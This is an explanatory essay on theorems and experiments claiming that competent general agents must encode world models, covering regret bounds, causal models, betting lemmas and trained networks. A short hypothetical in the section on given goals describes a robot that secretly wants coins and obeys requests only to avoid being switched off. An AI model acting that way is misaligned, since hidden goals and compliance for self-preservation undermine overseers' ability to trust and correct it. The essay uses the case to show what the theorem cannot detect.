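An optimal robot turns right for every $r$ up to 6 and left from 7 onwards. The questioner divides this switching point by the number of tries, 10, and estimates the probability as 0.7. The exact match is partly luck, because an optimal robot would switch at 7 for any probability between about 0.65 and 0.74. The questioner can rebuild the full set of transition probabilities by repeating the questions for every state, action and next state. The robot doesn't have to complete any of these tasks, since the questioner uses only its first move.

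The goal also requires the robot to return to the rug after each try. This doesn't complicate the choice, because the robot can reach the rug from anywhere and has no deadline. It can follow a route on which every step has some chance of working and start again from wherever it is when a step fails, so it will eventually arrive with probability 1.

To show that no policy does better, Richens and colleagues imagine giving the agent an extra action that takes it straight back to the rug. Adding an action can't lower the best achievable chance of success, and with this one that chance equals the binomial figure in the table. The ordinary policy already achieves that figure without the extra action, so it is optimal. Which option is better therefore depends only on the probability that the questioner wants to know.

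An imperfect agent reveals a little less. If the robot turns left, its chance of success is at most $P(X \le r)$, and the definition of $\delta$ requires this to be at least $(1-\delta)P(X > r)$. A right turn gives the questioner the reverse inequality. At the switching point $r^*$, it follows that

$$P(X \le r^*) \ge \frac{1-\delta}{2-\delta} \quad \text{and} \quad P(X \ge r^*) \ge \frac{1-\delta}{2-\delta}$$

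For an optimal agent the fraction is 1/2, so $r^*$ is the median number of successes. For $\delta = 0.5$ it is 1/3, and the robot may switch at 6, 7 or 8. The estimate is therefore between 0.6 and 0.8, even if the robot's chance of success on every goal is as little as half the best possible.

The last step uses Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how far a value can be from the average if there is still a sizeable chance of results at least that extreme. For $N$ tries, the average number of successes is $NP$, and the inequality gives

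$$|r^* - NP| \le \sqrt{\frac{NP(1-P)}{1-\delta}}$$

Dividing this by $N$ gives a bound on the estimate. The first turn counts as one sub-goal and each try as two, so the depth is $n = 2N + 1$. Substituting this gives the formula in the theorem. The ten tries in the example make a goal of depth 21, for which the bound is 0.145. Depth 101 corresponds to 50 tries.

The bound is pessimistic for good agents. The median of a binomial distribution is always within 1 of its mean, so 50 tries with an optimal agent give an error of at most 0.02, while the general formula allows 0.065. Richens and colleagues also derive a sharper estimate for small $\delta$ and large $n$, in which the error is the sum of a term proportional to $\delta/\sqrt{n}$ and a term proportional to $1/n$.

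The procedure is least informative about rare events. If driving forward tips over a lamp 1% of the time, the chance that this never happens in 50 tries is about 61%. An optimal robot therefore prefers "at most 0 tips" to "more than 0 tips", and the questioner records the probability as zero. Richens and colleagues accept that an agent with limited depth or some regret may not have to learn about unlikely transitions at all. A recovered model could thus meet the theorem's standard of accuracy and still leave out a rare but serious accident.

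For any fixed $\delta$ below 1, the bound shrinks towards zero as the goals get longer. Richens and colleagues infer that an agent with a high failure rate must still have learned an accurate model if it can achieve sufficiently long goals. For example, the bound for an agent with $\delta = 0.9$ at depth 1,001 is 0.065, the same as for an optimal agent at depth 101.

But $\delta$ is unlikely to stay fixed as the goals get longer. Suppose the robot has a 1% chance of getting permanently stuck on each trip back to the rug. That alone makes its failure rate about 40% for 50 tries and over 99% for 500. The bound for $P = 0.7$ is then tightest at around 100 tries, where it is 0.076, and rises to 0.25 by 500 tries. So the guarantee is strongest for an agent that hardly ever makes mistakes it can't recover from.

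### Testing the procedure on trained agents

The theorem requires competence on every goal up to some depth, which few real agents will have. To test whether the procedure works anyway, Richens and colleagues generated a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, in which each action had at most five possible outcomes in each state. They trained agents on records of random movement 500 to 10,000 steps long, with ten agents for each length.

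They then used a simpler version of the procedure, in which the agent chooses between a run of successes and a run of failures. If the agent switches options when $N$ successes in a row are about as likely as $m$ failures in a row, the questioner can solve $P^N = (1-P)^m$ for $P$, the probability of success.

All the agents failed completely ($\delta = 1$) on some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about them, but the procedure still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error. With goals of depth 50, the average error was 0.157 for agents trained on 500 steps and 0.034 for agents trained on 10,000. As the agents became able to handle longer goals, the error fell at roughly the rate $1/\sqrt{n}$ that appears in the theorem. Asking about longer goals helped much less when the agent had little training. For the agents trained on 500 steps, going from depth 10 to depth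 600 reduced the error only from 0.171 to 0.155, presumably because the remaining error came from what the agents had learned.

These errors are hard to judge because it is unclear which transitions the average covers. The paper describes it as covering every combination of state, action and next state. In that case, guessing zero for every probability would give an average error of 0.05, since the 20 probabilities for each state and action sum to 1, and only agents trained on at least 4,000 steps ever beat that. The errors make more sense if the average covers only transitions that can happen. In 10,000 random steps, an agent tries each action in each state about 100 times, and estimating a probability of 0.2 from 100 tries typically gives an error of about 0.03.

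The larger limitation is that these agents were model-based. Each one estimated the transition probabilities from its record and used the estimates to plan. The procedure had access only to the agent's actions, so the experiment shows that it is possible to recover a model from the actions of an agent that has one, but not that an agent built without a model acquires one.

Letcher, Fellows and colleagues (2026) tested agents of the second kind in *Inverting the Bellman Equation*. These agents learn Q-values, which estimate the future reward from taking each action in each state. Normally, the environment determines the Q-values, but Letcher and colleagues worked backwards and searched for an environment that would make the agent's Q-values consistent.

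A single goal can leave this search without a unique answer. In a maze with one reward, the value of a square depends only on its distance from the reward, so two equally distant squares have the same value, and the search can't determine which of them a move leads to. Adding goals can remove the ambiguity. In Reacher, a simulated robot arm, four goals were enough to recover accurate dynamics. Letcher and colleagues then trained new policies entirely inside the recovered model. These policies were close to optimal at reaching particular speeds, even though the original agent had trained only on positions. This result is stronger evidence than the 2025 experiment provided that ordinary training leaves usable information about the environment in an agent. However, the method needs the agent's values as well as its choices.

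### Agents that pursue only immediate outcomes

At depth 1 the formula divides by zero, so it gives no bound. This could mean that short-sighted agents need no world model, or only that the proof doesn't cover them. Richens and colleagues settle the question with a second theorem about myopic agents, whose goals concern only what happens immediately after their first action. It shows that an optimal myopic agent's policy puts no bound on any single transition probability.

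This is because such an agent only needs to know which action is most likely to produce the desired outcome. Suppose the robot always drives forward when its goal is to be in the doorway at the next step. This is optimal if driving forward works 70% of the time and reversing works 20%, but also if every action works 1% of the time, or if every action works 99% of the time. The questioner therefore can't rule out any probability that driving forward works, and the same argument applies to every other transition.

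A myopic policy still contains some information about the environment. In the example, it shows that reversing does not work better than driving forward. Richens and colleagues' claim that no procedure can even partially determine the transition probabilities from such a policy is therefore true only of each probability taken separately.

The result depends on which goals the robot is given as well as on how soon they end. Suppose the questioner asks the robot either to drive forward and be in the doorway at the next step, or to reverse and be anywhere else. This goal takes only one step, but it has depth 2 because it combines an action now with a state next, so the second theorem doesn't cover it. If the robot drives forward, its chances of reaching the doorway by driving forward and by reversing must add up to at least 1. It also drives forward when asked only to reach the doorway, so driving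 forward must be at least as likely to work as reversing. Together, these choices show that driving forward works at least half the time.

So an agent has to know something about probabilities once its goals make it compare the chances of different outcomes. Repeated attempts make the comparison more precise, which is why the main theorem gives a tight bound only for long goals.

### Encoding a model and using one

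The proof shows that anyone with full access to the policy can calculate the transition probabilities. Richens and colleagues say they have proved only that there is "a world model encoded in the agent's policy, not its specific use" in planning, for example. They make no deeper claims about what the agent knows.

Richens and colleagues are less careful in their summaries for a wider audience. In the lay summary of *General agents need world models*, they conclude that there is "no capability without understanding", and their conference poster has the slogan "Agents = World models". Understanding, in the ordinary sense, would involve using the model.

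An agent could be optimal on every goal that the procedure uses by relying on a lookup table. The environment with 20 states and 5 actions has 2,000 transition probabilities, and finding each one with 50 tries takes up to 50 questions, or up to 100,000 in total. The agent could answer them all with a table of 2,000 switching points, one for each transition, plus at most 400 entries giving directions back to each state. To answer a question, it would look up the switching point and compare it with $r$.

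Each switching point is roughly 50 times the transition probability, so the table contains a world model, and the questioner would recover it. But the agent never predicts anything. If someone asked it to reach the kitchen within ten steps, it would have no entry to look up. Using the 2,000 numbers to plan a route would require a separate program.

Richens and colleagues suggest that learning a set of simple tasks could give an agent enough knowledge to generalise, in principle, to any task. They offer this as a possible explanation for abilities that AI systems develop without specific training. The lookup table encodes this knowledge but can't use it to generalise, so the explanation must also assume that the agent can use what its policy encodes.

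One could reasonably object that nobody will build such a table for a realistic agent. The theorem as stated assumes competence on every goal up to depth $n$, and Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, calculates that the number of these goals grows doubly exponentially with $n$. With 20 states and 5 actions, even one sub-goal can specify any of $2^{100}$ sets of state-action pairs. *What environment properties select agents for world modeling*, a LessWrong post, similarly notes that an infinite table could imitate an agent perfectly, but real systems have limited memory.

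This is a good reason to expect a broadly competent agent to calculate its answers, but it depends on a memory limit that the theorem doesn't assume. The proof also uses only the small set of goals that fits in a table, so its conclusion holds for any agent that is competent on that set.

The goals in the proof require very little planning. Cifuentes extends the theorem to agents that see only part of their environment, and observes that such an agent can move at random after its first action and still be optimal, because with no deadline it will eventually return to the right state. The agent only has to reason about its first choice, when it works out which of two outcomes is more likely. Cifuentes adds that the result might fail if agents also had to achieve their goals quickly.

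The theorem doesn't show where in a neural network the model would be, either. Richens and colleagues reason that it must be in the activations, because these determine the policy. This is correct for the activations across all goals taken together, but while the network pursues one goal, its activations only have to settle one comparison. A researcher who examined them during a single task might find nothing like a world model, even if the network as a whole satisfied the theorem.

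### The claim that there is no model-free path

Richens and colleagues conclude that there is no model-free path to general agents. They are responding to the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who argued in 1991 that the world is its own best model and that intelligent behaviour can come from interacting with it directly, without internal representation. The success of model-free agents seemed to support him. If the theorem is right, any such agent that can handle a wide range of long goals has learned an implicit model.

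The theorem doesn't refute the model-free approach if "model-free" has its usual meaning in reinforcement learning, which is that the training method doesn't learn transition probabilities explicitly. It implies that if such training produces a general enough agent, the agent's policy will contain information about the transition probabilities, whether or not anyone intended it to. The agents of Letcher and colleagues had model-free training, and their policies contained this information.

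The theorem rules out an agent that succeeds at all these goals but whose policy doesn't determine the transition probabilities. Richens and colleagues take this to mean that building a general agent is at least as hard as learning an accurate model of its environment. They infer that agents can't generalise reliably over long tasks in domains too complex to model. They think researchers might as well tackle modelling directly, using architectures with an explicit model.

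That recommendation goes further than the proof, which doesn't compare explicit and implicit models or show that either is easier to train. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026) explains that explicit models are attractive because they give an agent direct access to a learned transition mechanism, which it can use to simulate the future and plan. An implicit model in the theorem's sense need not provide this access, which may be a reason to build an explicit one.

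### Competence and given goals

Coherence theorems assume that an agent's choices obey axioms of rationality, and Richens and colleagues object that current AI systems don't satisfy these axioms. They also point out that one can attribute beliefs and a utility function even to a policy that chooses at random, which doesn't have to learn anything about its environment. Their own theorem assumes only that the agent is competent. They argue that this is easier to defend than presuming rationality, because competence can be measured.

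This seems right, although a tester who doesn't know the environment can't calculate $\delta$ exactly, because it compares the agent with the best possible policy. The tester can still find an upper limit, since no policy succeeds more than 100% of the time. An agent that achieves a goal in 60% of runs, for example, has a regret of at most 0.4 on it. In the either-or goals, one of the two options always has at least an even chance, so an optimal agent would succeed at least half the time, and a tester could certify that its $\delta$ is no more than 0.5 on these goals. At depth 101 and $P = 0.7$, the certified error bound would be 0.092 instead of 0.065.

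To test the robot's competence on exactly these goals, the tester would have to watch it drive forward from the rug many times, and could then estimate the probability just by counting. Such testing is therefore a roundabout way to obtain a model. The procedure is more useful if we have other reasons to believe that the agent is competent, because then we need only its answers.

The theorem also assumes that the agent pursues whatever goal the questioner gives it. Richens and colleagues explain this by comparing their procedure with planning and inverse reinforcement learning. Planning finds a policy from the environment and the goal, inverse reinforcement learning finds the goal from the environment and the policy, and their procedure finds the environment from the policy and the goal. Because the goal is an input, the theorem can't be evidence that competent agents have goals of their own.

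Suppose one robot only wants to do what its owner asks, while another wants to collect coins but goes along with every request because this keeps it switched on. If both achieve every requested goal equally well, both meet the theorem's conditions, and the questioner recovers the same transition probabilities from each. The questioner can't tell from these probabilities which robot wants coins.

If a robot's own aims do affect its answers, the questioner may get the environment wrong. A robot that turns left whatever the question, because it likes turning left, gives a switching point of 0, so the questioner would conclude that driving forward never leads to the doorway. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the robot's regret is close to 1 on some of the goals. But its answers alone don't distinguish it from an obedient robot in a home where the doorway is blocked.

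Richens and colleagues also describe a version for agents with mistaken beliefs. It assumes that the agent has a world model and acts almost optimally according to that model, so the result doesn't show that agents have world models. The same procedure then recovers what the agent believes about its environment, whether or not the beliefs are true. The agent must still be pursuing the goal that the questioner supplied.

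## World-model theorems with weaker assumptions

The 2025 theorem assumes that an agent sees the whole state of its environment, never randomises, and is competent at every goal up to some depth. Later theorems relax these assumptions one or two at a time, but each needs a stronger assumption elsewhere or reaches a weaker conclusion. A 2024 theorem instead keeps the agent's task fixed and concerns what the agent must know to cope with changes in its environment.

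### Adapting to a changed environment

*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) describes the environment as a causal network. The network has an arrow from each variable to those it directly affects, and it gives the probabilities of each variable's values given the values of its direct causes. An intervention changes a variable from outside, for example by fixing its value. The agent is told which intervention has taken place and has to perform well without practising in the changed environment.

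"Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models" proves that if an agent makes optimal decisions under a large class of interventions, those decisions determine the whole causal network over the variables that influence its score. If the agent has a little regret, the errors in the recovered probabilities grow in proportion to the regret, and weak causal links may be lost. The result holds for almost all networks. The exceptions require finely tuned probabilities or scores, for example ones that make a variable change the spread of the scores but never their average.

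Suppose a doctor has to guess, before meeting each patient on a ward, whether the patient is depressed, and gets a point for each correct guess. The ward's records show how depression and insomnia go together:

| | Sleeps badly | Sleeps well |
|---|---|---|
| Depressed | 50% | 10% |
| Not depressed | 10% | 30% |

The doctor now moves to a ward where a drug has cured everyone's insomnia. Assume that one of the two conditions causes the other and nothing else influences both. If depression causes insomnia, the drug has removed only a symptom, so 60% of the patients are still depressed and the best guess is "depressed". If insomnia causes depression, the share of depressed patients falls to what it was among good sleepers (10 in 40, or 25%), and the best guess is "not depressed". The table is the same in both cases, so a doctor who knows only the table can't tell which guess is better.

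To recover the exact figure, a questioner asks about wards where another treatment has also cured some patients' depression. A doctor who believes that 60% would otherwise be depressed switches to "not depressed" once more than one patient in six has been cured, because $0.6 \times 5/6 = 0.5$. The questioner can use this switching point to calculate the 60%, which reveals the direction of the arrow. If the doctor would have guessed "not depressed" from the start, the questioner mixes in patients who are certainly depressed instead. The general proof repeats this step for each variable in turn, working backwards from the score. The questioner has to know how the agent's decisions are scored.

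Richens and colleagues point out that an agent needs less knowledge to pursue many goals in one environment than to cope with outside changes to it. If depression and insomnia are both part of the environment's state, the transition probabilities give the chance of each combination after each action. An agent can use these probabilities to plan optimally for any goal, even though they are compatible with either condition causing the other. It has to know which causes which only if it must cope with outside changes to one of them.

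Transition probabilities contain some causal information, because they describe what happens when the agent acts. Nayebi shows that they don't determine what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. Suppose driving forward and reversing each get a robot through a doorway half the time. A hidden coin flip might decide whether both work or both fail, or it might decide which one works. The transition probabilities are the same in both cases, but after a failed attempt to drive forward, reversing would also have failed in the first case and would have succeeded in the second.

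The causal theorem makes two strong assumptions. The agent must cope with interventions on every relevant variable, including variables it never observes. The theorem also assumes that the agent's decision doesn't influence the variables that affect its score, which is true of a diagnosis or an image label but not of a robot's movements. Richens and Everitt adopted this second assumption to simplify the proofs and expect they could remove it.

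In a footnote about methods for inspecting neural networks, Richens and colleagues write that assuming low regret under interventions is "tantamount to assuming the agent has a causal world model to begin with". This doesn't make the theorem circular, because its premise is only about performance. But applying it requires evidence that an agent copes with nearly all interventions, which may be about as hard to get as direct evidence of a causal model.

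### Random choices and hidden states

Cifuentes can extend the 2025 theorem to random policies only for a failure rate $\delta$ below 0.5, because an agent can keep its regret to at most 0.5 without revealing what it knows. In the proof's either-or goals, an agent that tosses a coin to decide its first turn, and then carries out the option it is committed to as well as possible, succeeds half the time. When $\delta$ is below 0.5, the questioner looks for the point at which the agent's more probable first turn changes. For a transition probability of 0.7, 50 tries and $\delta = 0.2$, the error bound is 0.124, compared with 0.072 for an agent that never randomises.

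Cifuentes also reduces the range of goals. With ten tries, the options "at most $r$ successes" and "more than $r$ successes" together cover 1,024 sequences of success and failure. Cifuentes uses goals with only two sequences, a run of successes or a run of failures, as Richens and colleagues had done in their experiments. For agents that don't randomise and have $\delta$ below 0.5, the error then shrinks at the rate $(\log n)/n$ as the goals get longer, faster than the original $1/\sqrt{n}$.

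In the extension to hidden states, an agent can be optimal on these goals while moving at random after its first turn. Even a robot vacuum cleaner with no working sensors could qualify, and it might achieve a goal without ever finding out. It would only have to know that driving forward from the rug works 70% of the time. Cifuentes concludes that these goals test whether an agent can tell which event is more likely, not whether it can move around intelligently. The robot couldn't have learned the 70% figure from its own experience, but the theorem makes no assumption about where an agent's knowledge comes from.

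The theorem allows the agent to see less only if its goals are stated in terms of the true states, which the robot can't see and someone else has to observe. If the goals referred only to the robot's observations, which are always the same, it could be optimal while knowing nothing about its environment. Cifuentes leaves open which transition probabilities one could recover from agents that are good only at goals about their observations.

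### Average regret and the betting lemma

In the 2025 theorem, $\delta$ is the agent's largest regret on any goal, so complete failure on one goal removes the guarantee. Nayebi replaces the largest regret with the average regret over a set of tests, and also allows random policies. The proofs treat each test as a bet on whether some event will happen.

Suppose the more likely outcome has probability $\tfrac12 + m$, where $m$ is the margin, and the agent bets on the less likely outcome with probability $w$. Its chance of winning is

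$$(1-w)\left(\tfrac12 + m\right) + w\left(\tfrac12 - m\right) = \tfrac12 + m - 2mw$$

The best achievable chance is $\tfrac12 + m$. The regret is the shortfall $2mw$ as a fraction of this:

$$\delta = \frac{2mw}{\tfrac12 + m} = w \cdot \frac{4m}{1+2m}$$

This is the betting lemma. When $m = 0$, the event is a fair coin toss, so every bet is equally good and $w$ can't be inferred from regret. The larger the margin, the more each wrong bet adds to regret. At a margin of 0.25, the fraction is $2/3$, so an agent with regret $\delta$ makes the wrong bet with probability $1.5\,\delta$. At larger margins, an agent with the same regret makes the wrong bet less often.

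Suppose an agent's regret averages 0.05 over many tests, and a test has a clear answer if its margin is at least 0.25. The probability of a wrong bet, counted as zero on tests without a clear answer, averages at most $1.5 \times 0.05 = 0.075$ over all the tests. If half the tests have a clear answer, the average among those is at most 0.15. An agent can reach this limit. If it bets wrongly 15% of the time on events with a 75% chance, it wins 67.5% of those bets instead of 75%, a regret of 0.1. If the other tests are fair coin tosses, its overall average is 0.05.

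When the agent can see the full state, applying the lemma to the either-or goals again gives estimates of the transition probabilities. This may explain why the procedure of Richens and colleagues worked on agents that failed some goals completely. But the new bound limits only the average error over all transitions, and one of its terms, which is proportional to the average regret, doesn't shrink as the goals get longer. An agent can be entirely wrong about one transition in twenty, right about the rest, and still have an average regret of at most 0.05.

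Low average regret can also be misleading, because a robot can sometimes achieve it by giving the same answer to every question. In an environment with 20 states, the transition probabilities average 0.05. A robot that always bets on "at most $r$ successes" is wrong only when $r$ is below the typical number of successes. For a transition with probability $P$, that is true of roughly a fraction $P$ of the thresholds, so the robot's average regret is no more than about 0.05. Nayebi recognizes this sort of problem and says that the theorems for hidden states are informative only if clear yeses and clear noes are both reasonably common among the tests. The theorem for visible states has no such condition, so a tester would have to add one.

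### Bets about a partly hidden environment

When part of the state is hidden, Nayebi defines a world model by what the agent can predict about its own observations. A test specifies a series of actions and an event, such as moving forward twice and the camera then showing carpet. A predictive world model is anything inside the agent that determines the probabilities of such events, given what has happened so far. This is narrower than knowing the transition probabilities between the true states, but it avoids goals that the agent could achieve without noticing.

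Single bets show which events the agent considers more likely than not, but they don't reveal the probabilities. Suppose a door stays either open or closed all day, and a robot finds out which as soon as it first moves. In one home the door is open on 60% of days, and in another on 90%. Every test depends only on whether the door is open, so the best bets are the same in both homes, and even a perfect bettor's choices don't reveal which home it knows. Nayebi proves that single bets fail in this way, using an environment of the same form. The robot on the rug could try ten times, so the questioner could vary the required number of successes, but here each day gives only one try.

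Nayebi's solution is to offer the agent a choice between the event and a lottery with a known chance of winning. With ten lotteries, whose chances are 5%, 15% and so on up to 95%, an optimal robot prefers to bet on the door in six cases if it is open on 60% of days and in nine cases if it is open on 90%. Dividing by ten recovers the probability. For $K$ lotteries and an average regret of $\bar\delta$, the average squared error is at most

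$$2\bar\delta + \frac{1}{4K^2}$$

With ten lotteries, an optimal agent has a typical error of at most 0.05. The guarantee weakens quickly as regret rises, because mistakes near the switching point add little regret. At an average regret of 0.05, the bound on the typical error is 0.32. For example, a robot that acts as if the 60% door were open on 80% of days chooses wrongly only for the 65% and 75% lotteries, and its average regret is less than 0.03.

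### What memory has to keep apart

The betting lemma also leads to a theorem about memory. Suppose two corridors look identical, but driving forward leads to the charger 75% of the time in one and 25% of the time in the other. The robot can distinguish them only by remembering which room it came from. If its memory is the same in both corridors, it must bet the same way in each. Its probabilities of betting wrongly in the two corridors then add up to 1, so they average 1/2, and by the lemma its regret averages at least $\tfrac12 \times \tfrac23 = \tfrac13$. If such pairs make up 30% of the evaluation, its overall regret is at least 0.1. A robot with an average regret of 0.05 on the same evaluation must therefore remember something about where it came from.

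Wentworth's repaired theorem requires optimal play and pressure to save memory. Nayebi's theorem requires neither, but its conclusion is weaker. The agent's memory must distinguish histories that call for opposite confident bets, but it may also contain any amount of irrelevant detail, so a complete recording of the past would satisfy the theorem. If we also assume that two agents remember only the distinctions that confident bets require, then as their regret approaches zero, their memories must be identical up to relabelling.

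Two corollaries apply this to particular sets of tests. If the tests fall into separate kinds, such as finding rooms and predicting when people come home, low enough regret forces the agent to remember the distinctions each kind requires. Nayebi calls this informational modularity, but it doesn't require a separate component for each kind of test. The guarantee weakens for rare kinds. With an average regret of 0.05 and margins of 0.25, it guarantees nothing for a kind that makes up a tenth of the tests.

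The other corollary concerns hidden regimes. If the house follows different routines in term time and in the holidays, the best answer to "will the hall be empty at nine?" may change from yes to no even though the robot currently sees the same thing. If the robot's regret on such questions is low enough, its memory must track the regime. Nayebi compares variables like this to the emotional and bodily signals that influence an animal's behaviour, attention and learning across many tasks, but limits the comparison to functional organisation and doesn't commit to any theory of emotion or subjective experience. The comparison still goes further than the corollary, because a single stored bit that changed the robot's bets, but not its attention or learning, could satisfy the corollary.

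### Models of part of the environment

Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, argue that no realistic agent is good at everything, so a theorem should certify an agent's knowledge one transition at a time. They prove that a suboptimal agent that never randomises and chooses actions from only the current state and goal falls below any fixed standard on some sufficiently long goal. This doesn't contradict the 2025 theorem, which fixes a maximum goal depth, but it confirms that such an agent's regret can't stay fixed as goals get longer.

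Their procedure uses goals whose best achievable success probability depends on only one transition probability. With ten tries, the robot on the rug chooses between reaching the doorway exactly $r$ times and exactly $r+1$ times. The larger number is more likely whenever the probability exceeds $(r+1)/11$. If the true probability is 0.7, an optimal robot prefers seven successes to six, and also prefers seven to eight. The questioner learns that the probability is between 7/11 and 8/11 and estimates it as 0.68. For $n$ tries and regret $\delta$ below 0.5 on these goals, the error is at most

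$$\frac{1}{1-2\delta}\left(\frac{1}{2(n+1)} + \delta P(1-P)\right)$$

For nearly optimal agents, this is much tighter than the 2025 bound. In one comparison at $n = 100$, Lu and colleagues report a bound of 0.67%, while the older formula gives 5.31%. The second term doesn't shrink as $n$ grows, because neighbouring numbers of successes become almost equally likely and even a little regret allows the agent to confuse them.

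The main limitation is that the procedure can't certify a transition without knowing its true probability or having a good estimate of it. The procedure derives a range from the agent's choices and certifies the transition only if the true probability lies within that range. It can therefore confirm that an agent's choices agree with a known model, but it can't discover an unknown one. Lu and colleagues accept this and describe the true probability as an external reference for an audit. They found that estimates were more accurate for certified transitions than for the others, which is unsurprising because the procedure had already checked the certified ones against the true probabilities.

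A further theorem shows why Lu and colleagues want an outside reference. If an agent performs badly in the real environment, one can construct another environment where the same behaviour would count as good. Someone who sees only the behaviour and assumes the agent is competent may therefore infer the wrong environment. For this reason, Lu and colleagues make no claim about uncertified transitions, where the agent may have a bad model or may just plan badly.

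They also tried the method in a maze with 625 cells. When a task depended on certified transitions, the agent fetched a key and opened a door by a nearly optimal route. When it depended on uncertified ones, the agent often got stuck in loops. Like the agents in the 2025 experiments, these planned with an explicit model, so the maze shows only that certification can locate the good parts of one. (*Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs*, a 2026 paper by Khimya Khetarpal and colleagues, also concerns partial models, in this case with language models. Nayebi groups it with work on recovering models in fully observed environments.)

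Harwood and colleagues narrow the agent's abilities further, to maximising one reward. They show that the agent's policy contains $n \log_2 m$ bits of information about an environment with $n$ states and $m$ actions, provided the policy is exactly optimal, has no memory and never randomises. This amount doesn't depend on how far ahead the agent looks, so the policy of an agent that cares almost entirely about the next step contains as much information as that of one that weighs the distant future, though generally about different facts. In the 2025 theorem, by contrast, the agent's choices must reveal more when its goals are longer.

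The exact figure also depends on what the observer knew beforehand. Harwood and colleagues allow any initial beliefs that treat the actions as interchangeable, so that every policy is equally likely to be optimal. An observer who expects that driving forward is usually best learns less from a policy that drives forward, and one who is certain of the optimal policy learns nothing. For the robot with ten positions and four moves, fixing every transition probability to within about 0.01 would take well over a thousand bits. The optimal policy for one reward gives at most 20 bits, so an observer would need the policies for dozens of different rewards.

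### Prediction without a goal

None of these theorems derives a goal. Richens and Everitt define agents as goal-directed systems and assume that the questioner knows the utility function. Cifuentes and Lu and colleagues give the agent a goal with each question, and Harwood and colleagues specify the reward before asking which policy is optimal. Even the variable that tracks hidden regimes in Nayebi's corollary represents the agent's circumstances, and the corollary doesn't require the agent to prefer one regime to another.

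Some of the theorems don't require the agent to influence anything. In the causal theorem, the agent's decision has no effect on the variables that determine its score. In Nayebi's bets about a partly hidden environment, the test specifies the actions, and the agent only reports which outcome it expects. A forecasting program that watched through the robot vacuum cleaner's camera and answered questions about what the camera would show next, without controlling the motors, could meet Nayebi's conditions as well as the robot could.

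## Whether training and competition meet the theorems' premises

All the world-model theorems assume that the system is already competent. To apply one to a system produced by training, evolution or a market, we need a reason to think that selection produced the kind of competence the theorem requires. The system may fall far short of the best possible one. It may also have been selected on different tasks from the theorem's, or for good average performance when the theorem requires good performance in every case.

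### What a training score rewards

Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, writes the objective for training a general agent as

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{e,g}\left[\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r_g(s_t, a_t)\right]\right]$$

where $\pi$ is the policy, $e$ the environment, $g$ the task and $r_g$ the reward for that task. The inner average covers chance events within a run of $T$ steps, and the outer one covers all the environments and tasks.

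Regret is measured against the best of all possible policies, but no training run searches them all. A manufacturer might test a thousand control programs for a robot vacuum cleaner and ship the best one. If that program reaches the kitchen in 60 of 100 attempts and an ideal controller would reach it in 90, the regret is a third even though selection worked as intended.

Developers choose the distribution of training tasks, and the goals in the 2025 proof are unusual. For example, nobody trains a robot to drive forward from a rug ten times and reach the doorway at most six times. A robot could clean floors very well and still make the wrong first turn when given that goal.

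The score is also an average, which is enough for Nayebi's bounds but not for the 2025 theorem. Training does little to correct rare failures, because a task that comes up once in 10,000 runs contributes about 0.01% of the score if the rewards are similar in size. How much such an error matters depends on where it occurs. Lu and colleagues note that a realistic web task often depends on one step, such as logging in or submitting a checkout form, while mistakes about pages the agent never needs may do no harm.

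Current agents are uneven in this way. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures how coding agents are speeding up the company's research. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), OpenAI estimated that in October the agents completed, without human help, 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the estimate rose from 13% to 35%. Success also varied with the kind of work. Between August and mid-October, the success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that runs finished models for users.

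These success rates give only upper limits on average regret: 0.54 for the two-to-four-hour tasks, 0.21 for monitoring and 0.75 for serving code. If even an ideal agent could complete only two-thirds of the two-to-four-hour tasks, because the rest were unclear or impossible, the regret on them would be about 0.31. For comparison, an agent that tosses a coin on each of Nayebi's bets has a regret of only about 0.33 when the margin is 0.25.

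The set of tasks isn't fixed either. OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed what they delegate to the agents, so the rise in the success rate since March doesn't by itself show that the agents improved. If researchers learned which tasks the agents can do and delegated more of those, the success rate would rise even if the agents stayed the same.

### A network trained on orbits

Researchers can test directly for a world model in a small artificial world whose rules they know. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on ten million simulated solar systems to predict each planet's next position. Its predictions on new solar systems had an $R^2$ above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect.

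They then tested whether the network had learned Newton's law of gravitation, under which the force on a planet is proportional to $m_1 m_2 / r^2$, where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the two masses and $r$ is the distance between them. They trained the network further on examples of the correct forces and searched for the formula that best described its answers. The search returned a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems. One was $\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, which doesn't depend on the distance. When they gave a comparison system the true masses, positions and velocities, the same search recovered Newton's law every time.

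The experiment refutes the loose belief that near-perfect performance on a training task brings an understanding of the mechanism behind the data, but it isn't a counterexample to any of the theorems. The network chose no actions and had only one task. An orbit around a single sun is an ellipse, so a system can continue the curve without calculating a force. The network even has a predictive world model by Nayebi's standard, because something inside it determines the probabilities of the positions it was tested on in training.

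The test also depends on further training, so it measures what the network learns easily, which may differ from what it already contains. *From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) examined the inside of the same network and found a more basic problem. Vafa and colleagues had cut each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given every bin its own random starting vector, so at first the network treated neighbouring positions as unrelated. Training only partly repaired this. In the network's internal map, a circular orbit broke up into four blurry clouds, and a network can't calculate a force that depends on distances if it can't measure them well.

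Liu and colleagues then trained their own transformers on simpler orbits, using continuous coordinates. In the first ones, small errors built up until the predicted planet fell into the sun or flew off to infinity. Adding random noise to the past positions during training fixed the problem. So this kind of network could represent a good solution, but the usual training had not found it.

How well Liu and colleagues could decode each quantity from the network depended on how many past positions it was given. With 100, they could decode the dimensions of the ellipse almost perfectly ($R^2 \approx 0.998$) and the force less well (about 0.9). With only two, the pattern reversed, and the $R^2$ for the force was about 0.999. They call the first kind of network Keplerian and the second Newtonian. They decoded these quantities but didn't alter them, so the result doesn't show that the networks use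 them.

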